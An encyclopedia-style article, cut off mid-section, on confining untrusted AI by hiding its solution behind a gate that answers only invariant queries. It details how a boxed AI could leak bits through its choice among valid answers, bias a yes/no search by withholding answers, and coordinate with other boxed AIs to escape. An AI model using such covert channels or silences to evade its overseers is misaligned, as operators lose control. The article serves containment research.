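# Query-only access to hidden AI solutions as a way of containing AI

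## The problem of confining an AI and the proposal to hide its solution

Query-only access is a proposed way to get useful work from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its operators do not trust. The AI works on a problem inside a sealed computer system, the box, and its solution (a plan, a proof, a program or a design) stays there. A small trusted program, the gate, first checks the solution against a specification, the formal condition that every acceptable solution must satisfy. People outside can then ask only restricted questions about the solution, such as "what is the next action?", and the gate sends back the answers.

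The scheme belongs to research on AI containment, or "boxing". Some of this research aims to make the container secure. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), for example, proposed guidelines for container software that would prevent information leakage and resist social engineering and cyberattacks from inside. But the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) likewise notes that a completely contained machine cannot help with any real-world problem.

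Some output therefore has to leave the box. One modest choice is an "oracle", a boxed AI that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) starts from the problem that an oracle can still affect the world through its answers. A sufficiently skilled one might persuade its keepers to give it more control. In informal experiments where one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, the oracle players got themselves "released" surprisingly often.

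Releasing only answers that a trusted program has checked can block wrong answers but not hidden messages, because most problems have many correct answers and the AI picks one of them. Suppose the task is to list ten parcels for a delivery van, in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 correct lists, and the checker would accept any of them. The AI's choice of list can therefore convey log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits, which is enough to spell any four-letter word.

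### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs a service program owned by someone else and must give it confidential data. The program may do the job badly, which leaves the customer with incorrect output as evidence, or it may leak the data to its owner, usually without any sign. The confinement problem is to make such leaks impossible for any program, even one written to leak.

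The service can leak data by writing it into a file in its owner's directory. It can also do so more subtly, by varying how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, so that another program on the same machine can pick up the message from changes in the machine's speed. With a suitable code, any nonzero effect on speed, however small, can transmit the information reliably.

Nobody can block the bill, because the service's owner has to receive a copy, and the service can encode the customer's data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a standard form for bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate it, he proposed letting the customer set the bill. He admitted that this sounds absurd but noted that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the charge, and the vendor may refuse the order. The service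 then cannot influence the amount its owner sees. Where such control is too burdensome, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may instead accept a limit on the channel's capacity.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for channels not meant to carry information, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. He counted the bill for using the program as a legitimate channel. A boxed AI's answer is also a legitimate channel, so stronger isolation does not close it.

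Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI and called it the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". In Lampson's version, a service leaks its customer's secrets to an accomplice. A boxed AI might also have an accomplice, perhaps another AI system, but it can equally well direct its message at the user, and that message can be anything it wants people or machines outside to receive.

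Setting the bill oneself works only for a customer who can compute the right amount. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) considers a customer who can tell only whether a bill is roughly plausible. She no longer has a guarantee of confinement, only a limit on how many bits can leak, equal to the channel's capacity times the number of messages. He also argues that a low limit on leaked bits need not mean a low limit on harm. Anyone who accepts any solution that meets a loose specification is in the same position as this customer.

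### Messages inside correct output

Steganography hides a message inside output that looks ordinary and correct. Unlike cryptography, which conceals what a message says, it conceals that there is a message at all. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) recount the story of a postal censor who, as a wartime-style precaution, changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor did not need to know the code to remove the hidden message, because replacing a phrase with another of the same meaning was enough.

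The scientific study of hidden communication goes back to 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. The story was based on a practical problem in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report facts such as the number of missiles but not their location. Each side therefore had to ask what information the other's equipment could hide in a truthful report. Someone who wants true answers from an untrusted AI is in much the same position.

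In one simple method, the prisoners, Alice and Bob, share a secret key and a function that uses it to turn any sentence into a 0 or a 1. Alice writes an ordinary sentence and computes its bit. If the bit matches the next one in her message, she keeps the sentence. Otherwise, about half the time, she rephrases it and tries again. Bob applies the same function to each sentence to recover the message. Synonyms are the obvious choices to use, but Anderson and Petitcolas point to others, such as which details of a coastline a mapmaker keeps, or the order in which a program saves and restores its registers. In each case, the sender chooses among alternatives that serve the reader equally well.

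Even a good inspector can miss a hidden message if the outsider meant to read it holds a key that the inspector lacks. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that hidden messages can be undetectable to any inspector with realistic computing power, provided that the channel always leaves the sender some choice. The proof assumes a shared key, a sender who can freely sample ordinary messages, and the existence of one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography). An AI that can generate many valid solutions comes close to meeting the sampling requirement. It is less clear whether it shares a key with anyone, though Schroeder de Witt notes that capable agents can do without one if the channel leaves them enough freedom.

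The censor's method does not depend on detection. Anderson and Petitcolas observe that a warden who knows all the equivalences the sender is using may be able to block the channel completely by overwriting the sender's choices with his own. This requires separating the content cleanly from the arbitrary choices around it, which is possible in a sorted parcel list but hard in an essay or a large computer program.

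### The 2024 proposal

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, set out the proposal in a short online comment in September 2024, when he was directing Safeguarded AI, a British programme on AI whose output comes with proofs. The discussion was about whether simple, provable code could gate an untrusted AI that drives a car, and another participant had objected that the AI could use steganography. Dalrymple replied with a series of cases, from easy to hard. In each, he tried to take away the AI's choices instead of searching its output for hidden messages.

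The easiest case is a specification proven to have exactly one solution, such as "the smallest prime number above one million." The AI can only return the right number or fail, so it has no freedom to hide anything in its answer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2010), had already described a way to force an untrusted "genie" to give the first valid proof in dictionary order, in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* Uniqueness only prevents the AI from hiding a message in the solution, and the solution itself may still be harmful.

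Slightly harder problems have solutions that differ only in ways the operator has declared irrelevant, such as the order of the parcels. Such solutions are equivalent. The gate can sort the list or, more generally, normalize the solution, which means replacing it with one fixed representative of all the solutions equivalent to it. Whichever of the 3,628,800 lists the AI writes, the gate outputs the same one.

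Normalization can be hard. Two computer programs may behave identically even if their code has nothing in common, and no general procedure turns every program into a standard form that depends only on its behaviour. For such cases, Dalrymple proposed making the box interactive, so that users never see the solution and can only run queries on it, such as "next action please". For each query, the user must prove that it is an invariant query, one that gets the same answer from any two equivalent solutions. Permitted queries therefore cannot reveal the irrelevant differences between equivalent solutions, which remain inside the box.

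However, most real-world problems have many acceptable strategies that lead to different behaviour, and no invariant query can conceal which one the AI chose. For these problems, Dalrymple proposed proving an upper bound on the logarithm of the number of non-equivalent solutions, to limit the AI's channel to a very low rate. He suggested that perhaps two bits a day would be acceptable. When there are too many solutions for that, as there often will be, he hoped to have the behaviour drawn at random from the acceptable possibilities, with a proof that the AI has barely biased the draw. He said that he had not worked out the details.

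The comment contains no theorem and describes no implementation, but its parts have long histories in computer science and cryptography and can be examined one at a time.

### From problem to answer

Four parties take part. The operator runs the box, writes the specification, declares which differences are irrelevant and installs the gate. The AI produces the solution. The gate checks solutions and queries, and only it can send answers out. The user asks the questions and acts on the answers. One person may be both operator and user, but it helps to keep the roles apart, since the operator decides what the gate will accept and the user is affected by the replies.

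In the delivery van example, the operator loads ten addresses, a road map and the hour promised to each customer. The specification requires a route that reaches every address within its promised hour, plus a list of the parcels to put on board, and the operator declares the order of that list irrelevant. The AI searches for a route and passes its solution to the gate, which checks every arrival time and stores the solution if it passes. The AI's work is then finished, and the operator can switch it off.

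The user, here the driver, asks "where do I go next?" and attaches a proof that the answer does not depend on the order of the parcel list. The same proof covers every later question of the same form. The gate checks the proof, looks up the route, returns "14 Mill Lane" in a fixed format and adds the exchange to the transcript, the full record of queries and answers that the user sees. If the driver had asked which parcel is first in the stored list, the gate would have rejected the question. The AI could have put any of the ten parcels first, so the answer could have carried up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information chosen by the AI.

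If exactly eight routes meet all the promised hours, the AI's choice among them can convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The driver can't raise this limit by asking more questions, because the route and the questions determine every reply. The AI can also fail on purpose, and this ninth possible outcome raises the limit to about 3.2 bits. The limit holds only if the gate's timing reveals no information. If the gate replied as soon as the AI had finished, the AI could send more bits by finishing early or late.

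### Three separate guarantees

People may expect a "hidden" solution to provide any of three protections, each of which needs its own tools: that the AI cannot influence the user through its choice of solution, that the user cannot learn the solution, or that the AI cannot learn what the user asks.

Dalrymple wanted users to be free from the AI's influence. In its strict form, this is a case of noninterference, which means that what an observer sees does not change when a hidden choice changes. Let T(u, s) be the transcript that a user with questioning strategy u gets from solution s. The AI has no influence through its choice if T(u, s) = T(u, s′) for every pair of acceptable solutions s and s′. Canonical solutions achieve this fully because a fixed rule, rather than the AI, selects them. Invariant queries achieve it among equivalent solutions, and a leakage bound limits any remaining influence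 by setting a maximum, in bits, on the AI's effect on the transcript.

Query-only access does not keep the solution secret. After asking "where do I go next?" ten times, the driver knows the entire route. Dalrymple proposed hiding the solution because normalizing it may be too hard, and he would have been content to publish it wherever the gate could normalize it. An operator who wants to keep a dangerous solution from the user, such as a design that could serve as a weapon, must consider how much the user can reconstruct from oracle access, which means seeing a function's outputs without seeing how it computes them. Limits on the number and kind of queries then matter a great deal. Zero-knowledge proofs help with a related need by letting a checker verify that a hidden solution is correct without learning anything else about it.

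Hiding the solution does not stop the AI from sending messages. A reply of "14 Mill Lane" leaves most of the route unknown, but the AI may have chosen that address over others for its own reasons. Even a zero-knowledge proof can carry a message if the AI writes it, because such proofs use random numbers, which the AI could instead choose deliberately.

Privacy of the questions matters because they can show the AI what the user is doing and what the outside world is like, and an AI that sees them as they arrive can fit its replies to the person asking. In the van example, the operator easily keeps the questions private by switching the AI off before the first one. This protection fails if the AI later runs again with a record of what people asked. Lampson's first rule for confinement was therefore that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If the AI has to stay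 on and answer questions itself, private information retrieval (PIR) lets a user fetch an item from a database without revealing to the database which one. But if the AI wrote the database, the fetched item can still contain whatever the AI put there.

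## Unique and canonical solutions

If a specification has exactly one solution, the AI can only choose whether to answer or fail, which conveys at most one bit per problem. Few useful problems have only one solution, so the operator usually has to make the solution unique.

The easy way to make a solution canonical is to normalize it. For any solution s, the gate computes a normal form c(s). This form must be equivalent to s, so that it is still correct, and c(s) must equal c(s′) whenever s and s′ are equivalent. Sorting a parcel list meets both conditions, as does reducing a fraction to lowest terms, which turns 6/8, 9/12 and 75/100 into 3/4. The gate needs only the solution itself to do this.

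A normal form leaves the AI free to choose between solutions that are not equivalent, such as two different routes. Removing that choice requires a rule that picks a single solution, such as the first in dictionary order, and such a rule is much harder to enforce. The gate can check that a route is valid by examining the route alone, but this isn't enough to show that it is the first valid route, because the gate must also verify that every earlier candidate fails.

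### Searching by yes or no

Christiano's 2010 scheme was an attempt to get the first solution anyway. He imagined the AI as a hostile genie in a bottle, with a filter (the gate) between it and the operator. The genie gives the filter a candidate proof of some theorem, and the filter reports only whether the proof passed its check. The report always comes after a fixed time, say ten minutes, so that the genie cannot signal by varying the delay. Each question gives the operator one bit and none of the genie's text.

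This is enough to recover a whole proof. The operator asks one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds, at length n. He then asks for a proof of length n that begins with 0. The first bit is 0 if the filter reports success and 1 otherwise. He finds the remaining bits one at a time in the same way. The proof he assembles from these reports is the shortest the genies could find and, among proofs of that length, the first in dictionary order.

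Christiano said the search would take two questions per bit. A commenter, jimrandomh, broke this down into n questions for the length of an n-bit solution and n for its bits, and compared it with brute force, which would have to try about 2ⁿ candidates. At ten minutes a question, asked one at a time, finding a trillion-bit proof would still take about 38 million years.

Christiano also described a shortcut that needs only about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours. The operator finds the proof's length by binary search, asking whether there is a proof of at most half a trillion bits and then repeatedly halving the range. This takes about 40 questions, since log₂ of a trillion is about 40.

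The other 40 go to an idea from the computer scientists Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. Suppose N proofs of the right length exist. The filter adds random constraints that each rule out half of all strings, typically by requiring that a randomly chosen set of positions contain an even number of 1s (or an odd number, depending on a coin flip). About N/2ᵏ proofs survive k constraints, so only one or two remain when k is close to log₂ N. The operator doesn't know N in advance but can find the right k by another binary search, asking each time whether any proof meets the first k constraints on a fixed list. Finally a genie sends the whole proof, and the filter can let it out because no other proof would pass. Christiano noted in the comments that this produces a random proof and not the first one. For containment a random proof is just as good, since the filter's coin flips determine which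 proof comes out.

Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, in *Is Valiant–Vazirani’s Isolation Probability Improvable?*, studied procedures that add constraints without any help. The Valiant–Vazirani procedure leaves exactly one solution with a probability of only about 1/n, where n is the number of variables. They proved that no fast procedure of this kind can raise that probability above 2/3 unless small circuits can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few complexity theorists expect. Christiano's search escapes this limit by questioning the genies, which can solve the problem and whose answers show when to stop adding constraints. The search therefore depends on those answers being truthful.

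### Steering by silence

The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), where each variable is true or false, has five solutions: 010, 011, 101, 110 and 111, where 010 means that only x₂ is true. If an untruthful AI could hand over any one of them, its choice could carry log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

The gate then searches for the first solution. It requests a solution beginning with 0, and an honest AI submits 010 or 011, so the first bit is 0. It next requests one beginning with 00, but none exists because x₁ and x₂ would both be false, so the second bit is 1. Finally, it requests 010, the AI submits it, and the search ends.

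Suppose instead that the AI submits nothing when the gate asks for a solution beginning with 0. The gate concludes that the first bit is 1. It asks for a solution beginning with 10, and the AI submits 101. It asks for 100, which really does fail, and so it arrives at 101. One false "no" has moved the result from 010 to 101. With other silences the AI can reach any solution it likes:

| Result | Requests the AI falsely leaves unanswered |
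| --- | --- |
| 010 | none |
| 011 | 010 |
| 101 | 0… |
| 110 | 0…, 10… |
| 111 | 0…, 10…, 110 |

All five strings satisfy the formula, so a final check catches nothing, and the AI has its 2.3 bits back.

Random constraints do not help. Suppose the first constraint is that x₁ and x₃ are equal, which leaves 010, 101 and 111, and the second is that x₁ and x₂ are equal, which leaves only 111. An honest AI confirms that a solution meets both, and the gate releases 111. If the AI stays silent about the second constraint, the gate stops at the first, and the AI can send any of the three remaining solutions as its final message. If the solution is a trillion-bit proof, an AI that denies that any solution meets even one constraint can send a complete proof of its own choosing.

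The commenter apophenia pointed out under Christiano's post that a genie can prove a "yes" by showing a solution, but has no comparable way to prove a "no". So the AI must either prove its negative answers or have a reason not to withhold solutions.

### Christiano's incentive and its withdrawal

Christiano assumed a genie that cares more about its own release than about anything it could do to humanity. The operator commits to freeing every genie whose proof passes and destroying every genie that offers none. A genie cannot fake a "yes", so it can lie only by withholding a proof, which would get it destroyed. A commenter named Jack observed that the rule also destroys genies whose question has no solution. Christiano answered that such a genie has no influence, because nothing it does can change the filter's report. The genie stands for an AI whose only goal is that someone presses a reward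 button before a punishment button. Christiano thought that goal much easier to build in than human values.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked why the operator needs this scheme if the genie fears punishment for lying, since the operator could then ask for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano replied that the operator cannot punish a lie he cannot recognise. If the operator asks for one bit at a time, the genie can tell only one kind of lie, and the operator punishes it every time. This answer is fair as long as each genie decides for itself.

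The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He appealed to timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also deciding for other agents that reason the same way. Genies in separate bottles could then predict one another and coordinate without communicating, even if they wanted different things. A commenter called nshepperd gave an example in which one genie wants paperclips, another staples and another spoons. Each stays silent unless it can submit a proof that also carries a message that leads its readers to build a free AI, which then makes some of what each genie wants.

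jimrandomh replied that this misreads the game. Cooperation tempts the players of a prisoner's dilemma because both do better when both cooperate. Genies that put avoiding punishment above everything else have no such common gain, since nothing the others offer can make up for it. But he did not expect real AIs to have such preferences. An AI that hoped to take over the world might also hope to undo its punishment afterwards. Christiano, for his part, conceded that nshepperd's plot would break the scheme if it were possible, and said that he needed AIs for which a reward now outweighs control of the world later.

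The commenter cousin_it worried that an AI reasoning about which worlds are likely to contain it might infer, from its own program, that people run many AIs in boxes, and then conspire with AIs it has never met. One reader objected that this might take unlimited memory and time. Still, in a first edit to his post, Christiano accepted that he could not prove how a rational agent would behave. An AI that wants its reward button pressed might hold back because it suspects it is a simulation, and that someone will press the real button only if the simulated AI holds back.

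He abandoned the scheme after an April 2012 comment by Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory. The comment referred him to Wei Dai's puzzle *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In the puzzle, an AI that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, a powerful being has given the AI a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had it been even, a rival that wants only staples would have received a universe that can yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before they knew the digit, both AIs would have agreed that the winner should hand its universe to the loser, because an even chance of 10²⁰ is better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. The question is whether the paperclip AI should honour that bargain now that it knows it has won and has nothing more to gain.

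The genies may be in the same position before they start searching. None knows whether its question has a solution, and those whose questions have none will be destroyed even if they are honest. Each could therefore commit in advance to a pact in which any genie that finds a proof withholds it when this helps an ally escape, and the escaped AI rescues or rewards the others. Christiano replied that he had learned a lot since 2010 and that the scheme does not work. He added that he had stated his original problem too loosely for it to be a real challenge.

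Neither side proved its case. If the genie has exactly the preferences that jimrandomh described and nobody can reverse the punishment, it has no reason to withhold a proof. If an escaped AI could undo the punishment, even a genie that cares only about avoiding it might join the pact. Whether rational agents would keep such a pact is also unsettled. In the discussion of Wei Dai's puzzle, one participant argued that an informed winner should keep everything, changed his mind more than once, and ended by saying that he was confused. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which builds partly on Christiano's ideas, considers a variant of the puzzle and offers only an idea that "seems to work". An operator who used the scheme would be taking a risk on this unsettled question. He would also have to know the AI's preferences exactly, and with that knowledge he would have much less need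 of a box.

### Proving that nothing comes earlier

Another reader, Oscar Cunningham, had suggested that the genie prove that its solution is the shortest. Christiano doubted that it could. An AI might be able to prove a deep theorem but unable to prove that no shorter proof exists. Complexity theorists have independently studied how hard such proofs are.

Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, introduced algorithms, later called pseudo-deterministic, that use random numbers but return the same correct solution on almost every run. One of them finds a point where a given polynomial is not zero. For the polynomial xy, it first tries x = 0, which gives zero for every y. It then tries x = 1, which leaves the polynomial y. Since y = 0 gives zero and y = 1 does not, almost every run returns (1, 1). The method is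 the same as Christiano's search, except that a fast random test can tell whether a polynomial is zero everywhere, so a "no" is as reliable as a "yes".

Gat and Goldwasser proved that the resemblance is general. A search problem has an algorithm of this kind if and only if a deterministic procedure can solve it by asking yes-or-no questions that a fast randomized algorithm answers reliably. Every question must have a definite answer. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich warns in a commentary on his Oded's Choices page, *Probabilistic Search Algorithms and their Cryptographic Applications*, that questions outside the range where the answering algorithm works may get arbitrary replies, which can lead the search to different solutions.

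When the gate cannot answer the questions itself, an untrusted helper may be able to prove the answers. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) defines the requirements for such proofs. Every problem x that has a solution must have one fixed solution s(x). With an honest helper, the checker outputs s(x) with probability at least 2/3. With any dishonest helper, the checker outputs either s(x) or nothing, again with probability at least 2/3. Repetition can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. If the AI is the helper and the gate is the checker, the AI can no longer steer the search by staying silent, because it gets no solution out if it fails to prove a "no".

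The main example is matching two graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. A solution relabels the nodes of one graph to turn it into the other, and there may be many solutions. Two squares have eight, from four rotations and four reflections, so the AI's choice among them can carry three bits. The gate therefore accepts only the first solution in dictionary order. If the AI's relabelling sends node 1 to node 3, the gate can easily check that it works, but the AI must also prove that no valid relabelling sends node 1 to node 1 or node 2.

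To test the claim about node 2, the gate marks node 1 in the first graph and node 2 in the second. It secretly picks one of the graphs by coin flip, shuffles the labels of the unmarked nodes, and asks the AI which graph it picked. If some relabelling sends node 1 to node 2, the shuffled graphs look alike and the AI can only guess. Its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. If no such relabelling exists, the graphs differ, and a capable AI answers correctly every time. The gate can run the tests for all nodes in parallel, so the exchange takes only a fixed number of rounds.

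Goldwasser and colleagues give a second method, which is close to sorting. The AI proves to the gate that it has described all the symmetries of one graph. The gate then uses these symmetries and any valid relabelling to compute the first valid relabelling itself, so it does not matter which one the AI supplies.

Proving that a solution is the canonical one takes much more work for NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. Examples include satisfying large logical formulas and deciding whether a van can meet a set of delivery windows. An AI can in principle prove that a satisfying assignment comes first in dictionary order, but the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. The known method also needs a helper that can solve any problem that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if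 a fixed number of rounds were enough for any NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of problem classes, would collapse to its third level. Most theorists believe the hierarchy is infinite, so a fixed number is almost certainly not enough. The result holds for any rule that picks the canonical solution, not just dictionary order.

That statement is about worst cases. Many particular problems have short proofs that no solution comes earlier, as the request for 00 did above, and for some whole families of easier problems the proofs can be checked quickly. Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2019), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, looked for problems where checking that a solution is canonical takes less work than finding any solution. One is linear programming, where the task is to maximise a quantity such as profit under linear limits. Every such problem has a companion,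 the dual, whose solutions each set a ceiling on that quantity, so a plan that reaches the ceiling must be optimal. By slightly perturbing the problem, the prover can also show that its plan comes last in dictionary order among the optimal ones. Choosing the last solution works as well as choosing the first. For d variables and constraints, checking takes about d² steps, while the best methods known at the time needed about d^2.37 to find a solution.

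| Problem | Work for the prover | Work for the checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero | n² | n^1.5 |
| A set in one collection that overlaps every set in another (total size m) | m² | m |
| Two perpendicular vectors among n vectors of length d | n²d² | nd |

These running times, from Goemans and colleagues, leave out logarithmic factors. For a list of a million numbers, the first row means roughly a trillion steps for the AI and a billion for the gate. All three follow the same pattern. Whenever there are quickly checkable proofs both that a solution exists and that none does, a search by yes-or-no questions gives a quickly checkable proof that a solution is the first.

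The cryptographic uses these researchers had in mind are close to containment. Suppose an authority publishes numbers on which everyone's encryption will depend. It might have picked them because it knows a secret weakness in them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the authority prove that its numbers are canonical, because others would then know that it could not have picked different ones.

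### Questions with one correct probability

Another way to get uniqueness is to ask only for quantities that have a single correct value. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use this idea as part of their case for a "Scientist AI", a system without goals that would form theories from data, weigh them by Bayes' rule and answer questions with probabilities. They argue that if a question had several equally correct answers, a hidden agent inside the system could choose among them to influence events. They therefore want a training objective with one optimum, so that each question has only one valid probability.

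Bengio and colleagues note an exception to uniqueness. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) divided by P(X), so the right answer q is the number for which q × P(X) = P(X and Y). If X is impossible, both sides are zero and every q fits. A question with a contradictory premise therefore leaves the system free to choose its answer, much as Goldreich's ill-defined questions do. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions, and also those whose premise is very improbable, where small numerical errors could have the same effect.

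Predictions that affect what they predict raise a similar difficulty. A published forecast that a bank will fail can come true by setting off a run, but a forecast that the bank will survive might also come true if it were published instead. The predictor then effectively chooses between two correct answers. The proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That question has one answer, provided that its premise does not contradict the data. But that answer describes a world in which the forecast stayed secret, so it may not apply once a user reads it.

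The claim holds mathematically, because two perfect predictors must agree if they are given the same data, the same prior (the weights that the theories start with) and a possible premise. A real system only approximates a perfect predictor. If its answers are accurate to within 0.01 but it reports four decimal places, it can choose among about 200 values, which gives it over seven bits per answer. Rounding to one decimal place works as a normal form and cuts this to at most one bit, but that bit matters if it falls at the threshold where the user decides whether to act.

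A more serious problem for containment is that the gate cannot check the probabilities the system reports. It can test whether 101 satisfies a formula, but it has no comparable test for whether 0.37 is the correct probability of an event. If the system reports 0.6 instead, knowing that there is a unique right answer does not expose the error. Bengio and colleagues propose to estimate how far off the system might be and to set cautious thresholds accordingly. They also concede that training can miss a good theory entirely, and that only trying every theory would rule this out. They offer the reassurance that answers approach the correct ones as computing power grows, but this result describes the limit and gives no error bound for a particular system.

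Even the exact answer could carry an agenda if some of the theories behind it do. They credit this worry to Christiano, and reply that a theory with goals built in needs a longer description, with every ten extra bits cutting its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Such a theory would also waste computation that accurate prediction needs. This makes hidden agendas look unlikely, though they say the threat needs more research. Bengio argues similarly in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. That is good evidence against finding one by accident, but weaker evidence if something in the training favours them.

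*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) keeps the requirement of a single optimum but states that this "alone is not enough to prevent implicit agency in practice". It adds a rule that training must never reward or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers in the world. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, says its formal safety case for Scientist AI rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. Because the added rule applies to training, an operator who receives an AI that someone else trained cannot confirm from its answers that the trainer followed the rule.

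## Queries that cannot tell equivalent solutions apart

If the gate can neither compute a canonical solution nor efficiently check one, Dalrymple's fallback is to keep the AI's own solution in the box and answer only invariant queries about it.

Suppose that four committees, a, b, c and d, must each meet on one of three days, and that committees with a member in common must meet on different days. This is a graph-colouring problem in which the committees are nodes, the days are colours, and links join committees that share a member. Let the links be ab, bc, ca, bd and cd. Nodes a, b and c are all linked to one another, so they need three different colours, which can be assigned in 3! = 6 ways. Node d is linked to b and c, so it must have the same colour as a. There are therefore six valid colourings, and renaming the colours turns any one into any other. If the operator does not care which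 colour is which, all six are equivalent, but an AI that hands over a colouring can still send log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits by choosing among them.

In symbols, an invariant query q satisfies q(s) = q(t) whenever the solutions s and t are equivalent. Some queries about the colouring pass this test and others fail:

| Query | Answers from the six colourings | Invariant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do a and d share a colour? | yes in all six | yes |
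| Which nodes share a's colour? | a and d in all six | yes |
| What colour is a? | red, green or blue, in two colourings each | no |
| Which red node comes first in the alphabet? | a, b or c, in two colourings each | no |

The AI can answer "What colour is a?" in three ways, so its choice can carry about 1.6 bits of information. The answer to the query about red nodes can carry just as much, even though it is a node's name and contains no colour. A filter that only deleted colour names from the replies would not remove that information.

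The user can still learn everything that matters from the invariant queries. By asking which nodes go together, she learns that a and d form one group and that b and c are each in a group of their own. She can then assign Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday to the groups herself, since that choice is arbitrary.

### Noninterference

Noninterference comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for systems that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

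Goguen and Meseguer make this exact by modeling the system as a machine that changes state as users issue commands. Let w be any sequence of commands by any users, and let p(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with a user u if, for every w, u sees the same output after w as after p(w). A security policy is then a list of such statements about who must not interfere with whom. They include confinement, Lampson's problem, among the policies their method can express.

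A test that deletes all of the AI's commands is too strict for the box. If the driver of the delivery van saw the same replies whether or not the AI had submitted a route, the AI would be useless. The earlier condition, T(u, s) = T(u, s′), therefore compares the transcripts from two accepted solutions.

Goguen and Meseguer also leave out what people can infer by combining information they are allowed to have. The same limit applies here, since the driver can still piece together the whole route.

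### Why the transcript stays the same

Suppose the gate has stored one accepted solution, all accepted solutions are equivalent, and the gate answers only invariant queries. Then the user gets the same transcript whichever accepted solution the AI submitted, even if she chooses each query based on earlier answers.

The proof is by induction on the number of queries. Compare two runs with the same user, one in which the AI submitted s and one in which it submitted t. Before the first query, both transcripts are empty, so they agree. Suppose they agree after n queries. The user bases her next query on what she has seen, which is the same in both runs, so she asks the same query q. The gate returns q(s) in one run and q(t) in the other. These answers are equal because s and t are equivalent and q is invariant, so the transcripts still agree after n + 1 queries. If the user picks some of her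 queries by flipping coins, the argument applies to each sequence of flips, so each transcript has the same probability in both runs.

In the colouring example, the user might plan to ask next about b and c if a and d share a colour, and about b and d if they do not. Since a and d share a colour in all six colourings, the AI cannot get her to ask about b and d instead of b and c.

The restriction to invariant queries is also necessary. If a query is not invariant, it gives different answers for some pair of equivalent solutions, and an AI that can produce both can send a bit by choosing between them.

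When all accepted solutions are equivalent, the specification alone fixes the answer to every invariant query. The AI then saves the user the work of searching but adds no information. In the example, the user can see from the five links that a and d must share a colour. On a graph with ten thousand nodes, the user may have no practical way to work out which nodes must share a colour without help.

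The more differences the operator treats as irrelevant, the easier it is for all accepted solutions to be equivalent, but the fewer queries are invariant. An operator who declared any two timetables equivalent, even ones that group the committees differently, would have to refuse every question whose answer depends on the grouping. If the accepted solutions fall into several classes, the proof still holds within each class, and the AI's remaining influence is its choice of class.

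### Proving that a query is invariant

The gate can stay simple because users supply the proofs of invariance. Finding a proof can take ingenuity, but a small program can check one. The proof for "do a and d share a colour?" is short. Renaming never merges two colours or splits one, so two nodes share a colour after renaming exactly when they shared one before.

The user can get the proof from anyone, even an untrusted AI, because the gate will reject it if it is wrong. Letting that AI suggest which questions to ask is riskier, because its suggestions can influence her.

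The gate needs proofs because it cannot always determine whether a query is invariant by inspecting it. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute, and invariance is such a property. The gate will therefore reject some invariant queries because nobody has supplied a proof, which inconveniences the user but does not help the AI.

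Operators can spare users most of the work of proving that queries are invariant. One proof can cover a family of queries, such as "do x and y share a colour?" for every pair of nodes. An operator can also supply a small query language in which that question is the only way to get information about the colouring. Any query built from such questions with "and", "or", "not" and counting is then invariant because its parts are.

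Users have to adapt their questions. Someone who wants to compare the colours of a and d has to send the comparison as a single query, because the gate does not release the colours themselves.

A proof of invariance may assume that the stored solution meets the specification. For example, the query "if a and b share a colour, name it; otherwise reply 'fine'" is invariant among valid colourings because they all give the reply "fine". But if a bug in the gate let an invalid colouring through, the same query could reveal a colour the AI chose. With such a proof, keeping the AI's choices hidden depends on the solution checker as well as the proof checker.

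### The same rule in proof assistants

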